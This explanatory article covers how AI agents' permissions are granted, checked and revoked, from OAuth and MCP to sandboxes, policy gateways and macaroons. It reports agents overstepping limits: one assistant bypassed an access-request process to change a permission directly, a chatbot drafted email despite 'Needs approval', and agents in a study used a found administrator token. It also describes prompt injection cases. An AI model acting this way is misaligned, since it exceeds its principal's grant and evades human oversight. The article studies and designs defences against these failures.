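# How AI agents' permissions are granted, reviewed and revoked, and how companies compete on them

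## What an agent's permissions are

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using a language model to choose and operate tools. Given a goal in ordinary language, it may search files, run a program, fill in a web form or send an email. Most of these actions use or change something that belongs to someone, so the agent needs permissions, which a person or organisation must grant, review and eventually revoke. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

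A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading the files in a folder. A grant is the act, or the record, of giving an agent part of the principal's authority under stated conditions. Its scope is the set of resources and operations it covers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes permissions and grants from an agent's tools, which determine what the agent is able to do. For example, an assistant with a mail tool can write to anyone, but only the grant determines whom it is allowed to write to.

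### A report for one recipient

In Zhou and Zhang's example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a report from a set of approved records, have a second agent review it, and send the reviewed version to one named recipient outside the company, here called Alice. That request, within whatever limits the employer sets, is the grant.

An assistant that drafts a document from records and delivers it for an employee needs several separate permissions. It needs access to the place that holds the records. If it sends them to an outside analysis service instead of processing them locally, it also needs permission to disclose them to that service. Showing the draft to a reviewing agent means sharing it with another party, and the final delivery has to meet the employee's conditions on content, recipient and approval. Permission for one step does not cover the next, so an assistant that may read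 a record is not automatically allowed to send it. This matters more when an action is hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and calls for stricter controls on sending.

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in security engineering that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. For the report, the agent would be allowed only to read the approved records, share one draft with one reviewer and send one message to Alice.

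### The credential

The service that stores the records was not part of the employee's conversation with the assistant, so it needs a credential, meaning a key, password or token that proves a request is authorised. The crudest solution is for the employee to give the assistant her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with giving a password to any outside application. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, for as long as the password works. The owner cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

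Hardt's document defines the OAuth standard to avoid this by giving the application a credential of its own. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for her photos. The printing service never receives her password.

The same steps work for the report. The employee is the user ("resource owner" in OAuth's terms) and the assistant is the client. The assistant sends her browser to the authorisation server, which issues credentials for the file service. She signs in there and agrees to the access the assistant has requested. The server returns a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token, a string that represents a particular scope and lifetime. The assistant sends this token with each request, and the file service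 checks it before releasing a record.

The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, never to the file service, to get a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The underlying grant can therefore last much longer than an access token, so the token's lifetime alone does not show how long an agent will keep its access.

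### The check at each service

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software and data, and MCP has adopted OAuth. MCP's *Authorization* (revision of 28 July 2026) describes how a service should respond to a request that lacks the right token. If the assistant asks for a file with no token, the service refuses and can name the scope required, such as "files:read". If the assistant later tries to change a file with that read token, the service should refuse again and name "files:write", and the assistant can then ask the employee for wider access. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives two reasons for keeping tokens narrow. A thief who steals a token covering all files, databases and administrative functions can use all of them, and an administrator who cancels such a token stops all the work that depends on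 it.

Some details of the standard, however, can lead to broader permissions. A client that needs more access should request the new scope together with those it requested before, so the token tends to gain permissions over the course of a task. When a service does not name the scope it needs, the client requests every scope the service advertises. The guidance's rationale is that a general-purpose client does not know enough to choose, so the choice is left to the authorisation server and the user. That works only if services advertise a short list, and the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and tools that run as local programs on the user's machine take their credentials from their environment instead of following this procedure. An agent that connects through MCP may therefore hold narrow or very broad permissions.

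The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a service to reject any token issued for a different service, and forbids it from passing on a token it has received when it calls another service. An assistant with a token for reading files therefore cannot use it to send mail.

It needs a mail token too, and here the employee's conditions can disappear. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that correctly records the approved policy (send summary *S* to Alice) and then issues a credential that merely allows sending mail. The mail service validates this credential without error and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Every component has followed its own rules. What has failed is the translation between them, and Zhou and Zhang write the missing requirement as

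α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E the effects that those controls allow, and α a mapping of those effects back into the policy's own terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. A delivery to Bob falls outside ⟦P⟧, so the implementation breaks the condition even if the assistant never writes to Bob. Either the mail service must check the recipient and the content, or something else must do so before the request reaches it.

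### The handover and the end of the task

When the draft is ready, the assistant hands it to the reviewing agent, which needs access to little besides the draft. If the assistant also passed along its own credentials, the reviewer could read every record and send mail, and the logs would record the two agents as one. In *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from Huawei's research centre in Germany, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that the scope of permissions should narrow at each step along such a chain, which researchers call attenuation. They consider OAuth a poor fit for this because a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, and an agent that delegates to another agent on a user's behalf would need several nested tokens. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may carry out whatever it receives without questioning it, so a small misunderstanding at the top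 could be passed all the way down.

Once Alice receives her report, the assistant no longer needs any permissions. Its access token still works until it expires, and a refresh token may extend its access after that. Copies of the records and drafts may also remain in the assistant's storage. Standing access is permission that stays in force between tasks until someone removes it. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it would otherwise expire.

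### The confused deputy

An agent can hold valid credentials, use them only on services that accept them, and still do something that nobody authorised. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, which predates agents by decades. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

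The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which it was using for a given operation. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

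An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds one party's authority and reads another party's text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model will process. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this harder to fix than older kinds of attack. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that developers can train models to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC recommends thinking of such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy".

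An agent can try to bypass an approval process even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala recalls testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. This is one developer's anecdote and doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why the common shortcut of lending an agent an administrator's account is risky. With that account, the change would look legitimate, and the log would not show who had asked for it.

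### Why agents are harder to authorise than ordinary programs

Tymshare's engineers could, with effort, have examined every place in the compiler's code that wrote a file, but nobody can examine an agent's operations in advance, because the agent decides on them as it runs. Zhou and Zhang attribute the problem to three features of agent work.

**An agent's plan is incomplete when the user grants it permissions.** The agent may find that it needs a resource only after reading something else. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

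The permissions an agent needs depend on its plan as well as its task. Suppose the assistant could write an adequate report either by processing the approved records locally or by pulling a broader dataset and sending it to a hosted service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so a system that removes unused ones would leave them all in place. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent compare plans first. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g to quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions already granted. The agent looks for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, it can ask for more access, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. Which plan is better may depend on the employer's policy, for example when one exposes sensitive files to the agent and another exposes less sensitive ones to an outside company.

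**Text can influence the agent without having any authority over it.** A company directory that gives Alice's address helps the assistant make a choice that the employee has already permitted. Following an instruction in one of the records to send Bob a copy would exceed that permission. The model receives both as text relevant to the task. Restricting the form of the text does not solve this, as Zhou and Zhang show with a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft has approval for external release. Even if the source has no right to approve anything, a "yes" could still lead the agent to send confidential data out of the company.

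**An agent can act after its approval has ended, or more times than was approved.** The assistant may already have queued its message when the employee withdraws her approval or Alice changes jobs. Or the mail service may time out, leaving it unclear whether the message was sent. Conventional software handles a timeout by repeating the identical request under the same identifier, which allows a service to discard the duplicate. An agent may instead reword the message, split it in two or switch to another tool, so the service can't detect the duplicate. Similarly, an agent with permission to buy one item may delegate to two others, each with permission to buy one. Working in parallel, they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit.

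### Who controls which layer

At least five parties help determine what the assistant may do, though one company can fill several of these roles. For example, a model developer may also sell the agent software.

| Party | What it controls | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to instructions in what it reads | How likely the line about Bob is to sway the assistant |
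| Maker of the agent software | Which tools the agent has, which scopes it requests, when it pauses for an approval prompt | Whether it requests read access or full control of the files |
| Employer's administrator | Which agents may connect, and what staff may delegate to them | Whether any agent may send mail outside the company |
| User | The goal, and consent within the employer's limits | The choice of records and of Alice |
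| Service that holds the data | Which requests it accepts | Whether it refuses a write from a read-only token |

Training changes how likely an agent is to attempt something, whereas a service can refuse the attempt whatever prompted it. Biometric Update's contributor would therefore have the organisation decide what an employee may delegate and the receiving system enforce that decision. As Ibrahim and Li point out, an OAuth scope limits what an application may do for a user but does not define what the user herself may do, so the service still has to check the user's own permissions. The Model Context Protocol guidance also warns services not to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient on their own.

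When control is divided this way, a limit set by one party can easily fail to reach the party that could enforce it. The employee chose Alice but does not design the mail token, so the mail service can enforce that choice only if someone upstream passes it on. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that authorisation in such settings often depends on trust between several systems and organisations, and wants those relationships made explicit.

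Developers and their customers disagree about who should decide what an agent may do. It could be a person who answers a prompt before an action runs, an administrator who sets limits in advance and enforces them outside the model, or a second model that reviews what the first one proposes. They also disagree about how long a decision should last. The employee's consent could end once Alice has her report, or it could remain in force, so that next month's report goes out without anyone asking for consent again.

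## The case for approval by a person

The main argument for the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before it runs, is that only the user can extend the permissions she has given. Suppose the assistant preparing Alice's report needs a figure from a folder she never approved. She might well want it to open the folder, but it has no authority to do so until she authorises it, within her employer's limits. A fixed rule can apply a grant she has already made, and a second model can estimate whether an action falls within that grant, but neither can extend it.

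She may also know things that no rule records. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The policy would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and expose the passport number of one who never wants to share it. The employee may have heard that morning that Alice is leaving the client's firm, which a rule written in advance would not cover.

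A named approver can also be asked to explain a decision if the record links her to the action. Most software does not yet support this well. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten runtimes (the software frameworks that run agents). From their reading of the programming interfaces, they found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

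These arguments are about who has the right to decide, so they hold even if people are bad at spotting danger. But they depend on people reading what they approve, and Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts lead users to grant too much.

### What a prompt asks and what an answer saves

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic. In Manual mode, it asks the user before taking most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, though it doesn't ask before running commands it recognises as read-only. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command (`npm test`). The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about `npm test *`, approve it and switch to "auto mode" (in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user), or reject it.

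A plain yes approves only the current command, and the user is prompted again the next time a command needs approval. Other products call this "allow once". A plain no stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment to her refusal, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working.

Choosing "Don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. For a shell command, Claude Code writes the rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in the same code repository. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. A user who chooses this option for `npm test` saves a rule with an asterisk, which stands for any text, so the rule also allows that command with any options added. The position of the asterisk determines how much a rule covers. `git log *` allows one git subcommand, while `git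 *` allows all of them. Some programs run whatever command follows their name, so a rule for `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, a deletion command.

To help keep users from allowing more than they intend, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. Users can also write rules that always prompt or always refuse. The program checks refusal rules first, then rules that prompt, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad refusal. Users can remove a saved rule from a list, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call.

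According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 the company's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits the files and networks an agent can reach. Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, but asks before using the network or writing elsewhere. It also always asks before using a connected tool labelled destructive, which helps only if the tool's maker has labelled it correctly. An ordinary edit to a project file triggers a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode but not in Codex's default mode.

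Claude Code users who want approval by a person now have to opt in. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless a setting or the user's organisation changes that.

### Approving an action and approving a plan

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can accept the plan and either let auto mode carry it out or review each edit, or send the plan back.

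For Alice's report, an employee approving the plan would agree that the assistant will summarise the records, have the draft reviewed and write to Alice, whereas approving an action would mean agreeing to send a specific message and attachment to a specific address. The plan shows how the steps fit together, which helps because requests that each look reasonable can add up to something the employee would refuse. But the plan is still incomplete when it is approved, and may omit the detail that makes an action dangerous.

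Approving a plan in Claude Code also switches the session to a new permission mode, which determines which later actions require the user's approval. A user who thinks she has agreed only to a list of steps may also have let a reviewer model make the remaining decisions. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, cautions against treating an approved plan as permission for any method of carrying it out. He would approve a plan only if it named its side effects and a way to undo the changes. For individual commands, he recommends checking exactly which files, account or host the command touches, whether it is reversible, and whether it could expose a credential before approving it.

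### The survey and the five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, most of them research proposals, that let individual users have their own permission policies. They compared how each one specifies, derives and enforces a permission.

- **Specification** is how the user states what she wants. Six systems accept ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five take no explicit instruction. The others use security labels, structured rules or, in one case, any program the user cares to write.
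- **Derivation** is how the system turns that statement into an internal rule. It may use the user's rule exactly as written, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model translate it. Some systems have a model predict the rule from the user's request and its context.
- **Enforcement** is what happens when the agent acts. Ordinary code may check the action, a model may judge it, or the user may decide on the spot.

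An instruction can change meaning between these stages. For example, a model that turns "Don't send my records outside the firm" into a rule has to decide whether a hosted analysis service counts as outside. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce rules deterministically, meaning that no model judges compliance at run time. None of the 21 combines deterministic enforcement with formally defined rules and little work for the user.

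Only three of the 21 ask the user to decide while the agent is running. Commercial products rely much more on asking the user, as Michael and Roesner found when they tested five of them in May and June 2026. They set up fresh accounts, gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, and requested tasks under each available setting. Then they withdrew the access and tried again.

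| Agent | Control offered to the user | Problem or limit found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, desktop agent | Prompts for access to a folder | Old sessions kept their folder access, and the app offered no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that a permission covers | No way to approve anything in advance |
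| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | Used Gmail without the permission that chat mode required |
| Codex | Prompts, or an optional reviewer model | The reviewer applies to all tools in a session or to none |

The Claude chatbot result is the most serious for anyone relying on approval by a person, because the user had chosen to be asked. Michael and Roesner reproduced it on at least three occasions in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The browser's log marked the draft as needing no approval. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The only way to prevent this behaviour was to block the tool.

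All five products are closed and come from only two companies, so these tests show what users experienced in early summer, not how the software made its decisions. Still, Michael and Roesner seem right to complain that users often had to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer model they could barely control.

### Binding a "yes" to one operation

When an agent asks for approval in its own chat, it both writes the question and interprets the answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study by Shapira and others, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner.

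Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it is tied to the exact action that then runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which link an approval code to the amount and payee shown to the payer. Changing the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Their design, Agent Step-Up, places a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and the services it uses. When the assistant asks to send the report, the gateway turns the request into a standard description Δ, which includes the tool, the recipients and every other argument. It then computes

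h = H(JCS(Δ))

where JCS puts the description into a fixed format and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The gateway uses Δ to draw an approval card on the employee's phone, and the agent's own explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted. If the assistant had added Bob as a blind copy, the card would list him even if the explanation mentioned only Alice.

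The employee approves with a passkey, a private key held on her phone. The phone signs a challenge computed from h together with an identifier for this approval and a random value. The gateway then runs its stored operation once. If the agent submits different arguments, the gateway refuses. Anyone with the employee's public key can later verify which operation her phone signed.

This largely supplies the record that accountability needs, although a phone does not display the challenge it signs. The signature proves that her device approved an operation, but she saw that operation only if the approval page displayed it accurately. Kodathala and colleagues tested the design only with simulated approvers and language models, so their results do not show how people would use it. In those tests, the phone had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's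 own machine.

Agent Step-Up has its own version of "don't ask again", which is much narrower than an allow rule with a wildcard (*). The user can allow similar requests, but the recipients, accounts and file paths stay fixed, and only a capped amount or a length-limited text may vary. The permission covers one tool in one session and expires.

*Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for agent authorisation, uses a permit that works once, for one operation with specific arguments. A failed attempt also uses up the permit. If the message to Alice timed out, the assistant would have to ask the employee again before resending it, but this prevents a duplicate. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines approval of individual actions with limits that a person signs in advance. It keeps the agent's keys in hardware and links every action to the person who authorised it.

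### Rules stated by consequence

Approving each exact action takes a lot of the user's time, and technical allow rules are hard for most people to write. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried rules about consequences instead. Users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule covers every tool with that consequence.

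Yan built a proxy to decide which tools those are. A model reads each tool's name, description and input format, then assigns labels. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest, and if a label is uncertain, it prompts the user. The model's action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69 of 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Yan concludes that the proxy is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

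Yan also had 35 people without software backgrounds write such rules before supervising a simulated agent, with fixed labels so that the model's mistakes could not affect the result. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule leaves the user with the same prompts as before, though people who value context may be right to postpone a decision. The participants who wrote rules also blocked less overreach (actions that serve the user's goal but go beyond what she authorised) than people who were asked to approve every action.

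### Predicting the answer

Software could learn to make permission decisions for users who keep postponing them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 participants through Prolific, an online research platform. On a website built for the study, participants were asked to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in scenarios from areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They were told beforehand that some tools might be malicious or collect more data than they needed.

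Participants' answers were fairly consistent within a given context and often resembled those of other participants. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to predict people's decisions. They gave a language model examples of a person's earlier decisions and combined it with collaborative filtering, which drew on the choices of people with similar preferences. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted, but this left a substantial share of decisions unpredicted.

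Prediction was much less accurate for new users, at 66.9% without any permission history. History from just one to four requests improved accuracy by 10.8%. Participants also often shared too much or too little for the task, and a model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The study covered only access to data, so it offers no direct evidence about predicting whether someone would approve a payment or a deletion.

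If only the principal can extend her authority, then a predicted "yes" is not by itself consent, however accurate the prediction. It is evidence of what she would want, like the assistant's guess about the unapproved folder. This is clearer with collaborative filtering, where part of the evidence comes from strangers who have no authority over her data.

People do let others decide for them, though. A manager may let an assistant accept meetings for her, and she is bound by the ones he accepts. Similarly, an employee could knowingly turn on prediction for one kind of data, if she could see and reverse its decisions. She would then have consented to its use for that data, including some mistakes. The Claude chatbot's email draft does not meet this standard, because the user had selected "Needs approval". Two of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey also fail to meet it, because they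 learn from a user's choices but give her no way to prevent or undo what they learn.

Even if she agrees to the use of predicted answers, the log should distinguish them from answers she gave herself. Otherwise it would list her as the approver of requests she never saw.

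## The case for fixed limits outside the model

A person who approves actions one by one can miss a harmful one. Supporters of fixed limits want that action to fail whether or not anyone notices it. If the assistant has no permission to write to Bob, an instruction planted in a client record cannot make it do so, however persuasive the instruction is. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. Noyan objects that companies usually give an agent credentials at setup for every tool its role might need, so the agent holds all of them during every task.

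The limit has to be in software that the model cannot change, because an instruction such as "never write to Bob" is just text that the model weighs against other text.

For Alice's report, the employee's grant would come down to this:

| Agent | May read | May write | May send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The approved records and the reviewer's comments | The draft | The draft to the reviewing agent, and the reviewed version to Alice, once |
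| Reviewing agent | The draft | Its comments | The comments to the assistant |

Neither agent may do anything else. No single mechanism enforces the whole table, so supporters of this view usually combine several.

### The sandbox

A sandbox can enforce most of the "read" and "write" columns. In Codex, as of June 2026, the agent can edit the working folder freely, except for the project's version history (`.git`) and Codex's configuration folder (`.codex`), which are read-only. The operating system applies the same limits to every program Codex starts, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. Otherwise an agent could write a script to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. In the cloud version, OpenAI makes stored secrets available during setup, while software is being installed, and removes them before the agent starts work.

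A newer feature, still in beta in June, lets users write their own limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that mark each path "read", "write" or "deny" and each internet domain "allow" or "deny". For the report, the employee could deny the client's folder, mark the subfolder of approved records "read" and the drafts folder "write", and leave the network off. The approved subfolder would stay readable inside the denied folder because a rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, though for domains "deny" always overrides "allow".

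The profile cannot set the limits in the "send" column, because it governs commands that run on the employee's machine, while a connected mail tool has its own controls. If she opened the network to one hosted analysis service, the profile would limit where data could go but not which data went there. OpenAI also warns that a script written inside the sandbox can do damage later if someone runs it outside.

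*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits the agent for its own staff. Administrators permit only the read-only and workspace modes, and users cannot override this to give Codex full access. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When Codex needs to cross the sandbox boundary, it sends the request to a reviewer model, so the deployment does not rely on fixed limits alone. The post gives no figures on how often the limits stopped anything.

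### Checks on each tool call

To limit the assistant to one recipient, something has to inspect the message before it goes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a policy check between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the call's arguments. For the report, a simplified policy might be:

```
allow read_record  when id in [approved records]
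allow share_draft  when to == "reviewing-agent"
allow send_email   when to == "alice@client.example"
                    and cc.length == 0 and bcc.length == 0
                    and attachment == "reviewed-report.pdf"
```

Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches none. It would therefore block an email to Bob and send the assistant an error message with the reason and an instruction to try something else. Unlike a plain mail token, these conditions restrict who the assistant can email. They do not count calls, though, so the assistant could write to Alice twice unless the policy changed after the first message.

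Few users would write such a list for every task, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. Any other change is an expansion and goes to an approver, which the user can set to a person, automatic refusal or automatic acceptance.

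Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. It needs three more tools to do this, and adding them requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model that writes the policy is misled into proposing to add `send_email`, the solver classes the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

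Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that handle banking, Slack, travel and office work. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed their ordinary tasks about as well as without it. In both tests, GPT-4o, by now an old model, ran the agent and wrote the policies.

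In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show that a model can write good policies under attack, but they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, which matters only when someone is willing to refuse an expansion. The first policy alone had already reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results could cause the update step to loosen them. Requiring approval for updates that expand permissions addresses the last problem, provided the approver does not accept everything. Progent also does not control what an agent writes in its answers or prevent attacks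 that use only permitted calls, such as a product listing that tricks a shopping agent into preferring it.

### Permissions derived from the plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* that hand-written policies require security expertise and that using a model to help confine an agent offers no rigorous guarantee. MiniScope instead uses the existing hierarchy of services' OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope contains narrower ones. It selects the lowest-cost set of scopes that covers the tool calls in the agent's plan.

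The selection is an integer program, an optimisation in which each choice is a whole number. In its simplest form, each scope s has a cost w(s) that reflects how much it exposes, and a variable x(s) that is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not. The program minimises

Σ w(s)·x(s)

on the condition that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that permits it. If the assistant plans to read the approved records and send one message, the program would choose read access over full control of the files, because read access covers the plan and costs less.

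But there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the file service offers one scope for everything in the client's folder and another for everything the employee has written. Each covers the approved records, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases through its cost model and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs then decides whether to expose the client's other files or the employee's. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that scores agents on choosing the less privileged tool, avoids the problem by discarding scenarios in which it is unclear which tool is less privileged.

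Timing also matters when permissions come from a plan, because an attacker who can influence the plan can influence the permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a design for coding agents that starts with a prediction of what the task will need. The software that hosts the agent checks this prediction and turns it into an upper limit on permissions for the whole task, before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, it proposes the sub-agent's permissions, which must fall within that limit.

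### Tokens that only narrow

The reviewing agent should be able to read the draft and nothing else. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the assistant would have to ask the authorisation server for a new, smaller token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. It carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that depends on all of them. The service creates the first signature with a secret key K, and each new caveat produces a new signature from the previous one:

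sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
sigₙ = HMAC(sigₙ₋₁, caveatₙ)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the right key and infeasible to reverse. The assistant could take its token for the records and drafts, add the caveats "only the file draft-3" and "read only", and pass on the result with only the latest signature. The reviewing agent can add further caveats but cannot remove any, because that would require an earlier signature, which it never received. The file service has the key K, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and check that the request meets every caveat.

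Zhou and Zhang cite CAPMAS, a system in which a model chooses the scope of a task and macaroons, a type of access token, carry that scope from agent to agent. They point out that the cryptography prevents later agents from expanding the scope but does not ensure that the model chose it well. It also does not force the assistant to add caveats, which are further restrictions, before passing the token on.

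The assistant would still hold a powerful token. If it can use that token to reach the mail service directly, it can bypass a policy check that inspects only its official mail tool. An intermediary that holds the real credentials prevents this. The assistant asks the intermediary to send a message, and the intermediary checks the request, then sends the message with a credential the assistant never sees. MiniScope works this way within a session, according to Zhou and Zhang. So does SUDP, in which a custodian executes only an operation that matches the one the user approved, much like the gateway in Agent Step-Up.

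This arrangement moves trust to the intermediary, which holds everyone's credentials and so becomes an attractive target for attackers. But the intermediary is ordinary software that engineers can inspect, and text in a client record cannot change what it permits.

### Written rules and an enforced boundary

Many teams put a file of instructions in a code repository and rely on coding agents to follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforced limit. Dhuri, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and analysis code before running the agents in late October, and published the results in November.

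The part of the study that concerns permissions involved Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an agent that here ran a DeepSeek model. Each worked through tasks that tempted it to do one of four things:

- use an outdated route after the approved one refused its request
- use a powerful token it had found to reach a destructive function
- follow a planted instruction to send its own token elsewhere
- install an invented software package that a file in the repository recommended

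Each temptation had 15 runs with no instruction file, 15 with a rules file and 15 with a neutral file of similar length. The vendors' approval prompts were off. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that used no model and blocked a fixed list of requests to a mock service.

The agents tried to cross the limit in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate stopped all 11 requests. Of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, 7 had the same kinds of request reach the service, which refused them in 3 of those runs. OpenCode was the agent in all 5 of the runs where the gate stopped requests, and in 6 of the 7 where requests reached the service without it. In one run, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive function, at least one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file.

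The gate let nothing through, which is unsurprising because Dhuri wrote its list to match the temptations. It would have been useful to compare agents with and without the rules file when there was no other barrier, but an error in the script that ran the study kept both groups behind the gate for the first three temptations. The study therefore cannot show whether written rules keep agents from crossing. One result hints that they might. OpenCode used the token it found in all 5 of its runs without the file, while with the file it tried once and the gate blocked it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything.

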